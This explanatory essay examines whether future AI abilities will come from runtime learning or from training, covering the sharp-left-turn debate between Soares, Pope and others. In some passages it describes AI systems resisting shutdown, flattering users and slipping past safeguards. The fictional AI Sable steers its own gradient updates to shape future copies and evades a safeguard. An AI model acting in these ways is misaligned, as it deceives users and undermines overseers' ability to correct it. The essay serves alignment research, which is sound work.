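# Will AI capability gains come mainly from runtime learning rather than from training?

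## What does it mean to say that AI will gain its abilities at runtime?

Developers first train AI systems such as ChatGPT and Claude, and the public then uses them. Researchers disagree about which stage will supply the decisive abilities of future systems. In 2022 Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, argued that many of those abilities would come from outside training, and that a system's alignment would not keep up with them. Alignment means the match between what an AI system pursues and what its developers intend. Quintin Pope replied in April 2023 that human evolution, the main analogy behind Soares's view, gives no evidence for it. The answer matters because developers instil alignment largely through training, so abilities that a system gains some other way may come without it.

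### Training, weights and context

Suppose a shop wants a program that predicts the price of an order from the number of crates in it. The simplest neural network for this has one adjustable number, called a weight, which it multiplies by the number of crates to predict the price. Suppose the weight, *w*, starts at 1, and the training data contains an order of 2 crates that cost €6. The network predicts €2, which is €4 too low, so the squared error is 16.

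Gradient descent improves *w*. The developer's software works out how the error would change if *w* were slightly larger. Here the slope is −16, which means that raising *w* lowers the error, so the software raises *w*. With a step size of 0.1, *w* rises by 1.6 to 2.6, the prediction becomes €5.20 and the squared error drops to 0.64. A second step takes *w* to 2.92, and more steps bring it closer to 3. The pseudocode in *Understanding AI* uses the same loop of predicting, measuring the error, computing the gradients and subtracting a small multiple of them from the weights.

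During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text, called a token. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* explains that, for each batch of text, gradient descent computes how much better or worse the predictions would have been if each of billions or trillions of weights had been slightly different. (The article is on If Anyone Builds It, the site accompanying a 2025 book by Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI.) In reinforcement learning, which follows pretraining, developers score the model's attempts at tasks and adjust the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

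A language model's weights normally stay fixed while it is in use, but its input varies. The model responds to everything in its context window, the text it can take into account at once, which includes instructions, documents and its own earlier output. If it learned in training that a crate costs €3, and a user types that crates cost €5 this week, it can answer that two crates cost €10. It loses the new price when the conversation ends. *If Anyone Builds It* likens the models of 2024 to people with anterograde amnesia, who remember their lives up to some date but not what anyone told them yesterday.

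### Three kinds of runtime gain

"Runtime" is the time when a model is in use, and a system can get better at something during that time in more than one way.

A model can gain ability at runtime by spending more computation on the problem in front of it. It does only a limited amount of step-by-step work per token. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* counts about four sequential operations in each of the 126 layers of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, or roughly 500 steps per token. For a longer calculation, the model has to write down intermediate results and continue from them. Reasoning models, which appeared in late 2024, do this at length, and researchers call the resulting improvement inference scaling. For example, in August 2026 Anthropic described having an unreleased version of Claude work on the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the zeros of a particular function. Claude did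 not prove it, but it raised the proven minimum share of zeros that obey the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%.

Extra time does not help every model, however. *The rise and fall of Fable* (Nouri, 2026) quotes the Chinese developer Z.ai, which says its earlier models applied familiar techniques, made quick early gains and then stalled however long they ran. Z.ai says that GLM-5.1, which it built for long tasks, keeps revising its strategy and stays productive. The company is describing its own product, but its account suggests that how much a model gains at runtime depends on how its developers trained it, which complicates the dispute.

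A system can also keep knowledge, either in its context window or in notes that it stores and reads back later. The crate price would then still be available after the conversation ended. *Evaluating Memory Structure in LLM Agents* (Shutova, Olenina and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks over many steps, now rely on long-term memory to hold reusable knowledge and users' preferences. According to the paper, most tests of such memory focus on recalling facts, which a simple search over stored text can often do. "Memory" can therefore mean anything from a lookup table to something closer to accumulated expertise, and only the expertise would bear out Soares's prediction.

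Finally, a model can change its weights during use. The shop's network could take a few steps of gradient descent on this week's receipts and move *w* from 3 to 5. When a model does this for a particular input or problem, researchers call it test-time training. If such changes accumulate over long use without destroying earlier abilities, the result is continual learning, though a system might also achieve that with notes.

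Test-time training shows why "at runtime" and "outside gradient descent" are different ideas. It is gradient descent, and it happens at runtime. For alignment it also matters whether the developers' training signal, the error measure or score by which they shape the system, reaches what the system has learned. The two distinctions cross:

| When the learning happens | The training signal reaches it | The training signal does not reach it |
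|---|---|---|
| During training | Weight updates in pretraining and reinforcement learning | What a model works out in the middle of a long training task, before the next update |
| At runtime | Test-time training on an error measure that the developers chose | Notes and context that nobody scores |

Even when the training signal does reach the learning, it may carry little information about alignment. Gradient descent on receipts makes the network better at pricing crates but does not affect whether it would overcharge a customer. Developers also shape runtime learning indirectly. When they reward a model for finishing long tasks, they also reward whatever habits of reasoning and note-taking helped it finish. This influences how the model learns in use, though developers do not see what it will learn.

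### Soares's two essays

Soares made his case in two essays in the summer of 2022, only one of which is about where the gains come from. LessWrong's index of posts on the subject, *Sharp Left Turn*, dates the earlier essay, *A central AI alignment problem*, to 15 June. In it, Soares guesses that some team will eventually have a system that performs well far enough outside its training to master physics, bioengineering and psychology, "probably without needing explicit training for its most skilled feats". He points out that humans reached the moon although nobody bred them for rocketry. He calls the point at which a system generalises this far the sharp left turn, and he expects alignment to fail at the same time because capabilities generalise further than alignment does.

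He imagines a company, OpenMind, that trains an AI in video games and simulations. The AI learns to pursue objectives stated in English, to let certain characters remove it from a game, to refrain from strip-mining in Minecraft and to give correct answers to moral dilemmas. OpenMind concludes that alignment was easy. It has also trained the AI not to convince itself that bad situations are unlikely, and this training still works once the AI becomes generally capable, because it taught sound reasoning. But the training to accept removal fails, because a system with almost any goal does better by staying switched on.

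Soares explains the difference with the image of an attractor well, a hollow into which things roll from many starting points. He argues that many different training tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, that those lessons share a simple underlying logical structure, and that a system trained far enough will move towards that structure. But the well has "a free parameter", which is what the system is optimising for, and nothing pulls that parameter as strongly towards what the developers wanted. Steven Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, quotes a related version of the argument from Yudkowsky, in which training corrects false beliefs because they produce wrong predictions, but a goal that matches the intended one in every tested case and differs elsewhere produces no error for training to correct.

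Yudkowsky's point is correct but incomplete. How much damage follows depends on how a model extends its goals beyond the tested cases, which is an empirical question we cannot settle with the attractor image. Soares says he is summarising his position, not arguing for it. If language models answer moral questions as well as they answer other questions, he considers that hardly any evidence either way. He writes that a technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, and that systems passing certain capability thresholds without a sharp left turn might too, though he cannot say beforehand which thresholds.

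In a footnote, he rejects the common reading that he means recursive self-improvement, in which an AI redesigns itself into ever more capable versions. That could be one way to take the turn, but humans became far more capable than other animals without being able to redesign their own minds.

Nothing in this first essay requires runtime learning. Gradient descent could build the general reasoner by itself, and the finished weights would then work for physics as they had for Minecraft. The claim that gains come from outside training appears four weeks later, on 12 July, in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (Soares, 2022). Soares goes through other researchers' proposals as imagined dialogues and warns that he may be misrepresenting them.

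One dialogue concerns a plan that Soares associates with Ryan Greenblatt. Developers would train a second system alongside the AI to report what the AI knows, and a third to provoke bad behaviour so that gradient descent could remove it. Soares objects that the AI's recent gains "might not have come from gradient descent", just as humanity's technical knowledge grew rapidly through culture and not genes. Developers might then be unable to correct the behaviour through gradients, "at least not easily and quickly". He also objects that the AI's new concepts may become unreadable to the reporting system. If that system does keep pace, it has gone through a sharp left turn of its own, and someone has to ensure that its reports are honest.

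The other dialogue is with Vivek Hebbar. In Soares's telling, Hebbar holds that an AI learns a little from every gradient about both how to achieve things and what to achieve, so developers with a perfect measure of good outcomes could train a system until it was both capable and aligned. Soares answers that this assumes all the cognitive gains come from training. He expects many of them "to come from elsewhere", just as many human abilities are stored in textbooks. He writes that an intelligence can "snowball down" certain slopes, picking up capability but not alignment.

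His wording is stronger here than in the reply to Greenblatt, where he says only that the gains "might" have another origin. But he still says "many" rather than "most", and he doesn't estimate the share. He comes closest to "most" when he complains that Greenblatt's plan assumes the bulk of the gains come from "the slow grind of gradient descent". He also doesn't say what would take the place of culture and textbooks for a machine.

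### DeepMind's version

In August 2022 Victoria Krakovna, Vikrant Varma, Ramana Kumar and Mary Phuong, of DeepMind's alignment team, tried to fill that gap by breaking the sharp left turn into three claims. The first is that an AI's capabilities will generalise far, so that it does well in new domains without being optimised for them. The second is that alignment techniques that used to work will fail during this transition, so developers will need a different kind. The third is that humans will be unable to intervene, either because they don't notice in time or because they can't solve the problem fast enough. Two optional additions to the first claim raise the danger. Capabilities might improve in all domains at once, and they might do so abruptly.

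For the first claim, they listed ways a system could learn outside the optimisation process that made it. It might write documents to itself or search for prompts that improve its performance, and come to improve faster this way than through gradient descent. Developers might give it a memory, and its knowledge might grow to a critical point, with alignment methods appearing to work until then. Withholding memory may not prevent this, because a model's outputs enter the world and can later return as inputs. Some input, such as an explanation of how to reason step by step in a field, might also switch the model into a faster mode of thought, in which it does a week's worth of thinking with the computation it used to need for a day's.

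Gradient descent might find a general learning algorithm that replaces a collection of rules of thumb for separate domains and learns far faster. Training would then have produced the algorithm, but the model would use it to learn at runtime, so it is hard to say which should get credit for the resulting abilities. The same difficulty affects one proposed explanation for an abrupt jump in capabilities, which is that a few examples in a prompt can bring out skills that pretraining had already put in the weights. The improvement appears at runtime, although the model may have learned nothing new.

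Krakovna later commented that a more modest account of the danger needs only part of this. That account is the team's consensus view of how misaligned AI could lead to catastrophe, which accompanied *Threat Model Literature Review*. In her judgement, it requires capabilities to generalise far and humans to fail to intervene, but it does not require every capability to improve at once, or a sudden jump. It probably needs only a weak form of the claim about alignment techniques. They have to fail somehow, for instance because tools for inspecting a model miss its deceptive reasoning, but they need not be fundamentally unsuited to the new kind of system. Slow and uneven gains at runtime could therefore still be dangerous.

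Byrnes uses "sharp left turn" more narrowly, to mean only the arrival of open-ended autonomous learning. His meaning is closer to that of Soares's second essay than his first. Byrnes's example of such learning is a group of mathematicians who are locked in a building for a month with pens and paper and come out knowing more mathematics. He distinguishes such learning from making models larger and from having AI systems do AI research, and he allows that it could come gradually.

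### The 2025 book

Yudkowsky and Soares returned to the subject in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), where the runtime mechanism appears mainly in a story about a fictional AI called Sable. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a set of notes for a video retelling, quotes the relevant passages. Sable has a long-term memory and can learn while it runs. It thinks for sixteen hours on 200,000 chips. If each unit of thought were one English word, the same amount of thinking would take a person fourteen thousand years. Sable's makers have trained it not to escape, using methods that worked on earlier models. But Sable accumulates so many thoughts about how to think that it starts thinking in something like a new language, and a safeguard that should have raised the alarm fails to.

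The book then adds a step that the 2022 essays lack, in which Sable uses what it learned outside gradient descent to steer gradient descent. Sable knows that its makers will apply gradient descent the next day, based on its answers to a set of mathematics problems. While solving them, it repeats certain thoughts so that the update will strengthen those thoughts in its future copies. In the video, AI in Context has Sable fine-tune its own weights instead, partly to keep the story closer to current systems. Recursive self-improvement remains a separate possibility. According to If Anyone Builds It's *Why did you have Sable’s expansion phase go that way?*, the company in the story could have told Sable to improve itself, but Yudkowsky and Soares wanted a slow scenario that readers could follow.

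The book's main argument is about training. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* places this argument in chapter four, which compares gradient descent with natural selection. Evolution optimised humans for reproduction, but they use condoms to prevent it. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, from If Anyone Builds It, describes a similar problem in existing chatbots. Training often rewarded them for flattering users, and they seem to have developed something like an impulse to flatter. On this account, training gives a system the wrong goals before anyone uses it, and learning at runtime gives it more ways to act on them.

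## Does human evolution show that runtime learning will overtake training?

Soares bases his prediction largely on human history. Natural selection took millions of years to shape our ancestors' brains, through small genetic changes in each generation. People with those brains then learned during their lives and taught their children, and they went from stone tools to moon landings while their genes hardly changed. In the analogy, gradient descent corresponds to evolution, and what an AI works out for itself corresponds to human learning and culture. If the analogy holds, the AI's own learning will at some point overtake the training that produced it.

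### Pope's explanation of the human case

Both sides accept that human abilities rose sharply. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, attributes the rise to the easing of a bottleneck that AI developers don't have. In most species, animals learn a great deal during their lives but pass on only their genes, so what they learned is lost when they die. Human culture passes on some of what each generation learns, so children can start from what their parents knew.

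Pope estimates how much difference this makes by assuming that a brain updates itself twice a second and that a generation lasts 20 years, or about 630 million seconds. One brain then makes roughly 1.2 billion updates in the time evolution makes one. If culture preserves only one part in 10,000 of what people learn, that leaves about 120,000 updates, so culture advances roughly 100,000 times faster than evolution.

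This estimate treats one brain update as equal to one step of natural selection. Pope thinks the brain update is probably worth more, but it could be worth less, because a step of selection acts on a whole population and much of what a brain learns, such as how to walk, repeats what its parents' brains learned. Even if each update were worth a thousandth of an evolutionary step, culture would still be about 120 times faster than genetic evolution. The arithmetic shows convincingly that culture outpaces genes, but not why humans developed such a culture and other animals did not.

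Pope argues that AI developers never had this bottleneck. They put most of their computation into one large model, whose weights keep what it learns at each step of training. They train each new model from scratch, but with far more computation than the last. If each model used ten times as much as its predecessor, all the earlier models together would have used only about 11% as much as the newest, so recovering what they learned would add little.

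For an AI to take a sharp left turn by the same mechanism as humans, its developer would have to recreate three conditions. The developer would have to build a learning process inside the AI whose measure of success leaves out human values, just as the brain's reward system leaves out the number of one's descendants. It would also have to give this inner process billions of times more optimisation than the outer process that built it, and let it run without supervision. Pope compares this to a car company fitting landmines as hubcaps, and says other car makers can learn nothing from the explosions.

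He also points to experiments with Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning, in which an inner loop trains a network on a new task and an outer loop adjusts the network's starting weights so that it learns the next task faster. The inner loop used 10 to 40 times more computation than the outer loop. A later paper, *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?*, got about the same performance after removing almost all of the inner loop. Pope concludes that even a ratio of several orders of magnitude would be wasteful, let alone one of billions.

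That is good evidence about how developers train, but weaker evidence about what happens after release. The outer process then takes no steps until the developer trains the model again, while the model can keep adding to its notes. The ratio of inner to outer steps therefore has no upper limit during that time, although the model may learn nothing from many of the inner steps.

### Fast progress without a sharp left turn

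Pope still thinks AI could improve very quickly, in two ways. AI systems increasingly do AI research, which could speed up the development of better systems. An AI might also gather its own training data, for example by running and analysing biological experiments faster than human scientists can. He expects neither route to produce as large a jump as culture did, because neither suddenly introduces a learning process many orders of magnitude faster than the one before. Developers can also study both routes on existing systems. He expects the gains to be less general too, since humans became broadly capable by collecting knowledge in one domain after another.

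Pope expects alignment to survive the first route because it has survived advances made by human researchers. He lists eight alignment techniques, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, and eleven advances in capabilities, such as better ways to divide computation between model size and data. He expects none of the advances to interfere catastrophically with any of the techniques. Some combinations would need adjustment; for example, a model that looks up documents while it writes might need different settings for its alignment training, but he considers this ordinary engineering. His main exception is methods that depend on a model's internal structure, which a new design could make useless.

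The second route worries Pope more, because models get their values largely from their data. Training a model to act a certain way in one situation mostly makes it act similarly in similar situations, which is reassuring, but the longer-term effects of training models on the outputs of earlier models are harder to predict. He concedes that this route resembles human culture more than the first does.

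The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that techniques which work at current levels of ability may fail at higher ones. In a reply under Mowshowitz's *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* (2023), Pope said he was claiming only that having AI do the research would not *by itself* cause misalignment. This narrower claim is easier to defend, but it leaves open whether the more capable systems the research produces will be aligned.

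### Do other animals lack culture?

Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher, thinks Pope has the biology wrong. Animals pass on what they have learned through teaching and imitation, and they influence their offspring through chemical signals and changes to the environment, such as beaver dams. Many ways of doing this have evolved because it is so useful, so Kulveit finds it suspicious that a huge gain from transmitting more would have remained available. Perhaps something else changed first, such as the emergence of symbolic language, and made it worthwhile to transmit more.

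He imagines a world in which an ancestor who repeats the right 128 bits can cast a spell that raises its fitness by 50%. Its species could always have transmitted 128 bits, but fitness jumps only when one member happens to find the right ones. If the human transition was like that, a sudden jump in AI is easier to imagine.

Animal traditions do change. *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* describes how a young macaque called Imo began washing sweet potatoes in a stream in 1953. Within a decade the macaques were washing them repeatedly in seawater between bites, and by the 1980s some were digging secluded pools where others couldn't steal their food. Pope replies to Kulveit that such channels already carry as much as they can, so they give each generation a fixed advantage over what its genes provide rather than a growing one.

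Later work on culture partly supports him. Morgan and Feldman (2024), in *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, compared human culture with animal cultures and other forms of non-genetic inheritance. They found that accumulation and faithful copying are not unique to humans. Human culture is distinctive because it can keep producing new variations without reaching a limit. *The transition from animal to human culture* describes animal traditions as generally not improving at all, but it also describes human culture as having no evident ceiling.

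However, Morgan and Feldman explain the missing ceiling differently from Pope. In Arizona State University's *What makes human culture unique?* (2024), Morgan suggests that other animals may be unable to imagine long sequences of actions or goals within goals. For example, making breakfast for his sons requires him to fetch the pots, combine ingredients in the right order and watch the temperature, and each step has steps of its own. If he is right, the ceiling disappeared because individual minds changed, and passing more information between generations would not have been enough. His hypothesis contradicts Pope's remark that, beyond the bottleneck, there is nothing else to explain.

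The timing also fits Pope's account poorly. Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, counted the steps needed to make ancient stone tools and compared them with what primates and experimental toolmakers manage without accumulated knowledge. Tools became significantly more complex than that only after about 600,000 years ago. Farming and cities came hundreds of thousands of years later, so cumulative culture didn't quickly produce civilisation. A commenter on Pope's essay similarly argued that agriculture brought a second jump that Pope's account doesn't explain.

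### How much evidence is left?

Mowshowitz doubts that understanding a mechanism makes a historical case irrelevant. He thinks that if civilisation had grown slowly and steadily for millions of years, with people consciously trying to maximise their descendants, everyone would count that as evidence against a sharp left turn, so the opposite history must be some evidence for it. He also thinks the three conditions are too strict, because an inner process only needs to be strong enough that supervision fails, not billions of times stronger, to escape control. Pope replied that the conditions describe a repeat of the human mechanism, not every possible danger, and that Mowshowitz's alternative history is close to impossible.

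According to Pope, Soares's argument works if the human jump was likely given a general tendency of learning systems to produce such jumps, and unlikely otherwise. If the bottleneck would have produced the jump anyway, the jump is not evidence for or against that tendency.

This argument is correct, but its strength depends on how confident one is in the bottleneck. Someone who gives the general tendency a 20% chance before considering human history should stay at 20% if they are certain of Pope's explanation. If they give his explanation a 50% chance, and think that otherwise only the general tendency could have caused the jump, they should move to about 33%. At 90% confidence, they should move to about 22%. Much about the human transition remains unknown, so "no evidence" is too strong, and "weak evidence" seems about right.

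### Byrnes's designer

Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training, but still expects a sharp left turn. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, he compares the genome to the code a programmer writes to train a game-playing agent. In this analogy, a person's learning over a lifetime is the training run, the adult is the trained agent, and evolution is at most an automated search over a few settings in the code.

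He illustrates this with a story about Ev, a demigod who designed humans 100,000 years ago to spread their genes. She gave them a powerful learning algorithm, made injuries painful and sugar pleasant, tested them in Africa and left. When she returns in 2025, their brains are much the same, but they use contraceptives, play video games and take drugs to suppress their hunger. Hardly any of them are eager to donate sperm. They changed their own circumstances without new training data or bigger brains, and the drives she gave them now lead to behaviour she would not have predicted.

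Other writers reply that Ev should be pleased, since humans have survived and still have children. Byrnes answers that this depends on what exactly she wanted, and that she would be surprised either way. His conclusion is more modest than Soares's, because a surprise need not be a disaster. Developers can also supervise their systems, whereas Ev stayed away for 100,000 years. Byrnes accepts that supervision matters a great deal but doubts that people will keep up with an AI that makes discoveries on its own.

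Byrnes argues that the growth of knowledge requires three things: generating and passing on ideas, selecting the good ones, and building on those without limit. His main criticism of Pope is that Pope explains only the first. An AI that has read everything can pass on many ideas, but if it can't tell which are right, its errors will accumulate too. As of January 2025, Byrnes thought public models could select and build on ideas only within a context window or through further training.

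Pope also describes a form of selection in which a model produces many answers, a judge picks the better ones, the model trains on those, and the process repeats. This works as long as the judge can tell good answers from bad. It can improve a model a great deal in chess, where the rules determine who won, and in mathematics, where software can check a proof. In most other fields, the judge's scores eventually stop matching real quality. Byrnes replies that people developed mathematics for centuries without proof-checking software, and that their sense of which ideas make sense improved as they went. Their most important disagreement is probably whether an AI's judgement can improve in the same way, with little outside checking.

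In the LessWrong discussion of *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Byrnes proposed that such learning could also lead to fast takeoff. He cited AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at board games within days by playing against itself. Another commenter objected that any large, sudden improvement in algorithms would have the same effect, and saw no special reason to expect one here.

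Byrnes is mainly concerned with brain-like AGI, meaning artificial general intelligence that learns and thinks on the same principles as the human brain. He writes in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026) that such a system would keep learning and changing as it runs. Training and runtime learning would then be one process, as they are in a brain, so it would make little sense to ask which of them supplied more of the system's abilities.

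The reward function that the developers wrote would also continue to shape the system after release. Soares fears learning that the training signal doesn't reach. Here the signal would reach it, but might reward the wrong things in situations the programmers never imagined. Developers could pause the system to inspect its beliefs and desires, but they would have to keep doing so as these changed, and a less careful competitor could let its own system run without these checks. Byrnes attributes the good behaviour of today's language models to their learning mostly by imitation, so he doesn't expect it to carry over to this kind of system.

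### Does alignment generalise further than capabilities?

Beren Millidge (2024) reverses Soares's claim in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*, where he argues that judging an outcome is easier than bringing it about. It is usually easier to check a proof than to find one, and small children know what they want long before they can get it. He adds that people rarely cause problems by mistaking bad situations for good ones. The part of an AI system that scores behaviour during training is often a small addition to a much larger model. A system can also treat anything of uncertain value as bad, whereas acting effectively under uncertainty is much harder.

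Millidge makes a good case that capable AI systems will *understand* human values, but it is less clear that they will act on them. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* raises this objection, arguing that an AI's confusion about what its supervisors want isn't the main obstacle to alignment. Millidge himself warns that a capable system could find and exploit errors in the model that scores it. If judging is easier than doing, this also helps capabilities, because a system with a good judge can use Pope's procedure to improve itself.

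Experiments on current models have produced mixed results. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues replaced 5% of a model's reinforcement-learning data with conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction. The model did better than a comparison model on 44 of 53 alignment-related tests that were not part of that training, and significantly worse on three. Across all 53, it scored an average of 9.1 percentage points higher. In a separate run, using only health conversations for this data also reduced deception and cheating on unrelated tasks.

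By contrast, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes an attempt to instil alignment by training a model on documents. The training affected behaviour close to the training material, but models trained on aligned and misaligned documents scored similarly on realistic chat and agent tests. How far alignment spreads seems to depend on how developers instil it. Neither result covers the case that worries Byrnes, in which a system changes its own ideas and options over a long period.

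### Are shared notes a kind of culture?

Humans prove that learners can gain capabilities faster than the process that built them, so Soares is right on that point. But his close analogy between evolution and gradient descent fails, and even Byrnes, who shares his worry, rejects it. Pope's claim that AI has no bottleneck like death holds for training. It was much weaker for models in use, because they did not carry what they learned from one chat to the next, as Kulveit pointed out in 2023. Agents that keep and share notes avoid some of that loss.

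According to OECS, an online encyclopedia of cognitive science, a culture can accumulate improvements only if people preserve useful changes, and it does better if they copy whoever is most successful. Small or isolated groups can lose skills, as seems to have happened with complex tools in Tasmania. Preserving changes should be easy for AI agents, since software can copy a note exactly to any number of them. Deciding which changes to keep is harder. A programming agent can test whether a trick works, but an agent advising on business strategy may wait years to find out. Still, experiments with people show that copying whatever succeeds can improve a technology even when nobody understands why it works, so agents may not always need the kind of judgement Byrnes describes.

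The gain may also be smaller than it was for humans. Language models already absorb much of human culture during training, so notes add only what the agents discover themselves. One commenter on Pope's essay argued the opposite, that once an AI understands enough to build reliably on what it has read, that culture could suddenly become much more useful. Nobody has shown that such a threshold exists. But if Morgan and Feldman are right about humans, agents that can't combine their notes into ever longer procedures will level off as other animals' cultures did, however much they write down.

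## How do models learn while they run, and does their alignment survive it?

Given the input "1 → 2, 2 → 4, 3 →", a language model will usually answer 6, although its weights don't change as it reads. Researchers call this in-context learning. Some think the model runs a form of gradient descent internally as it processes the examples. If so, Soares seems to be wrong that such gains come from outside gradient descent.

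### In-context learning as gradient descent

The idea rests on a calculation by von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*. Suppose a learner predicts an output by multiplying the input *x* by a weight *w*. It has *N* examples, each with an input *x*ᵢ and an output *y*ᵢ, and its error is half the average squared difference between *wx*ᵢ and *y*ᵢ. The slope of this error is the average of (*wx*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)*x*ᵢ. If *w* starts at zero, one step of gradient descent with step size η therefore gives

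*w* = (η/*N*) Σ *y*ᵢ*x*ᵢ

and the learner's prediction for a new input *x* is

(η/*N*) Σ *y*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ · *x*).

For the examples 1 → 2 and 2 → 4, the first sum is 2 × 1 + 4 × 2 = 10. With η = 0.4 and two examples, η/*N* is 0.2, so the learned weight is 0.2 × 10 = 2, and an input of 3 gives 6.

A model can compute the second formula without storing *w* anywhere. Most language models are transformers, which use attention to draw on earlier tokens. An attention layer compares a "query" from the current token with a "key" from each earlier token, then adds up the earlier tokens' "values", each weighted by how well its key matches the query. If the query is *x*, the keys are the *x*ᵢ and the values are the *y*ᵢ, a simplified version called linear attention produces the same sum: 0.2 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6) = 6. Ordinary attention first turns the matches into positive weights that add up to one, so the equivalence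 is not exact.

The right step size depends on the examples. With 1 → 2 and 3 → 6, the same η would give a weight of 4, twice the correct value. A single layer has to use a step size that works well on average.

von Oswald and colleagues tested whether training finds this solution. They trained one linear attention layer on randomly generated linear problems with ten examples each, and rewarded it only for predicting the last output. Its error ended up identical to that of one step of gradient descent, and its weights matched the calculation apart from harmless rescaling. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) then proved that, on such data, no other setting of the layer does better.

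But language models learn from ordinary text, not from lists of regression problems. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, calculated that the construction would require more than 99.99% of the entries in some of LLaMA's attention matrices to be zero. The real matrices are far less sparse. They also found that LLaMA-7B's predictions changed when eight examples were reordered, whereas a gradient step on a whole set of examples gives the same result in any order. They concluded that the equivalence "remains an open hypothesis".

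Later evidence is mixed too. Narnoli and Surdeanu (2026), in *The Alchemy of Thought*, gave three language models and two simple classifiers the same examples from six text-classification datasets. On average, the language models agreed slightly more with a nearest-neighbour method, which copies the labels of the most similar examples, than with the kind of classifier that gradient descent trains. The contrast is weaker than it sounds, because the one-step formula also weights each example's vote by its similarity.

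Their other finding, which matters more for the dispute between Soares and Pope, is that the language models did much better than the classifiers when the examples were not very relevant. On a dataset of film reviews, with ten examples, the classifiers got 72% and 73% right and the language models between 90% and 93%. Narnoli and Surdeanu think the models drew on knowledge in their weights. This supports the DeepMind team's suggestion that a prompt may bring out existing skills without teaching new ones.

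### Whose objective does the model follow?

Context can also act like a change of weights without any gradient descent. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that attention lets the context change the input to the next layer. Suppose that layer multiplies its input by 3. If the context raises the input from 2 to 4, the output rises from 6 to 12. Keeping the input at 2 and raising the layer's weight from 3 to 6 would give the same output.

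In a real model the weight is a large matrix, and the equivalent change is "rank-1", meaning it affects the layer's response to only one direction of input. The change differs from token to token, so in general no single fixed change can replace the context exactly. It is a mathematical description of what the context does, and the model never computes it.

Dherin and colleagues show that these changes, added up token by token, have the form of gradient descent, but they point out that any series of added changes does. If a weight rises from 3 to 6, one can always define an error that falls as the weight rises and call the change a gradient step, so the term "gradient descent" is uninformative until someone specifies which error is falling. They have better evidence from linear problems, where the implied changes pointed in nearly the same direction as those from training the model on the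 examples.

The experiment by von Oswald and colleagues involves reducing two different errors. The researchers reduced the average error over many problems, which produced a layer that is good at fitting examples. When it runs, the layer reduces the error on whatever examples it is given, so if a user types in false prices, it learns the false prices. Even if language models do run gradient descent internally, that process would not be optimising the developers' objective. Soares's wording would then be wrong, but his worry would stand, because he fears learning that the developers' training signal does not reach. Von Oswald and colleagues call their trained networks "mesa-optimizers", a term from alignment research for learned systems that run an optimisation process of their own.

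Developers can still influence the inner process, for example by training a model to distrust some kinds of input.

Kaneko and Baldwin (2026), in *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, had a model produce eight answers to a question, put the answers and their scores in its input, and measured how much each answer's probability changed. The probability of high-scoring answers rose most. For the larger Llama 3 model, the rank correlation between score and change in probability was 0.74 on mathematics problems and 0.71 on reading comprehension. For a small Qwen model, it was about 0.5. When they shuffled the scores, the correlation fell to almost zero.

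Kaneko and Baldwin conclude that the models follow the written scores rather than the quality of the answers, which would mean that whoever writes the scores can steer the model for the length of a conversation. Their conclusion holds only if they compared the shuffled trials with the original scores. If they used the shuffled scores instead, the models were ignoring arbitrary numbers, which would be better for alignment.

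### Changing the weights during use

Context works best for small amounts of material. In *When Thoughts Become Memory*, Chlon and Huang (2026) compared putting data in a model's context with training the model on it. For air pressure around wing sections, their test favoured context in two out of three runs when there were 32 example designs, but favoured training in every run when there were 128. A system that gathers a lot of experience may therefore need to change its weights.

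Test-time training trains a model for one input or problem while it runs. According to *Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), it began in 2020 with a method for classifying corrupted images. The system rotated the image, trained itself to predict the rotation, and then classified the image. Nobody had to label the image for this training, because the rotation the system had applied was the correct answer.

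Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, apply the idea to open research problems. Their method, TTT-Discover, starts with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and a problem whose solutions a computer can score, such as writing the fastest program for a calculation on a graphics chip. It then repeats the following steps 50 times:

1. It picks eight starting points from its earlier solutions, favouring those with high scores but also trying neglected ones.
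2. The model makes 64 attempts from each, or 512 in all.
3. Software runs and scores the attempts, with zero for any that fail a validity check.
4. One step of gradient descent makes the better attempts more likely, and the attempts join the pool of earlier solutions.

Ordinary reinforcement learning raises the average score, but a researcher needs only one excellent solution. TTT-Discover therefore maximises the logarithm of the average of *e*^(β*R*), where *R* is the score and β sets how much the best attempts count. Suppose one strategy always scores 5, and another scores 10 a tenth of the time and 0 otherwise. The safe strategy has the higher average, 5 against 1. Under the new measure with β = 1, the risky strategy ranks higher, at about 7.7 against 5.

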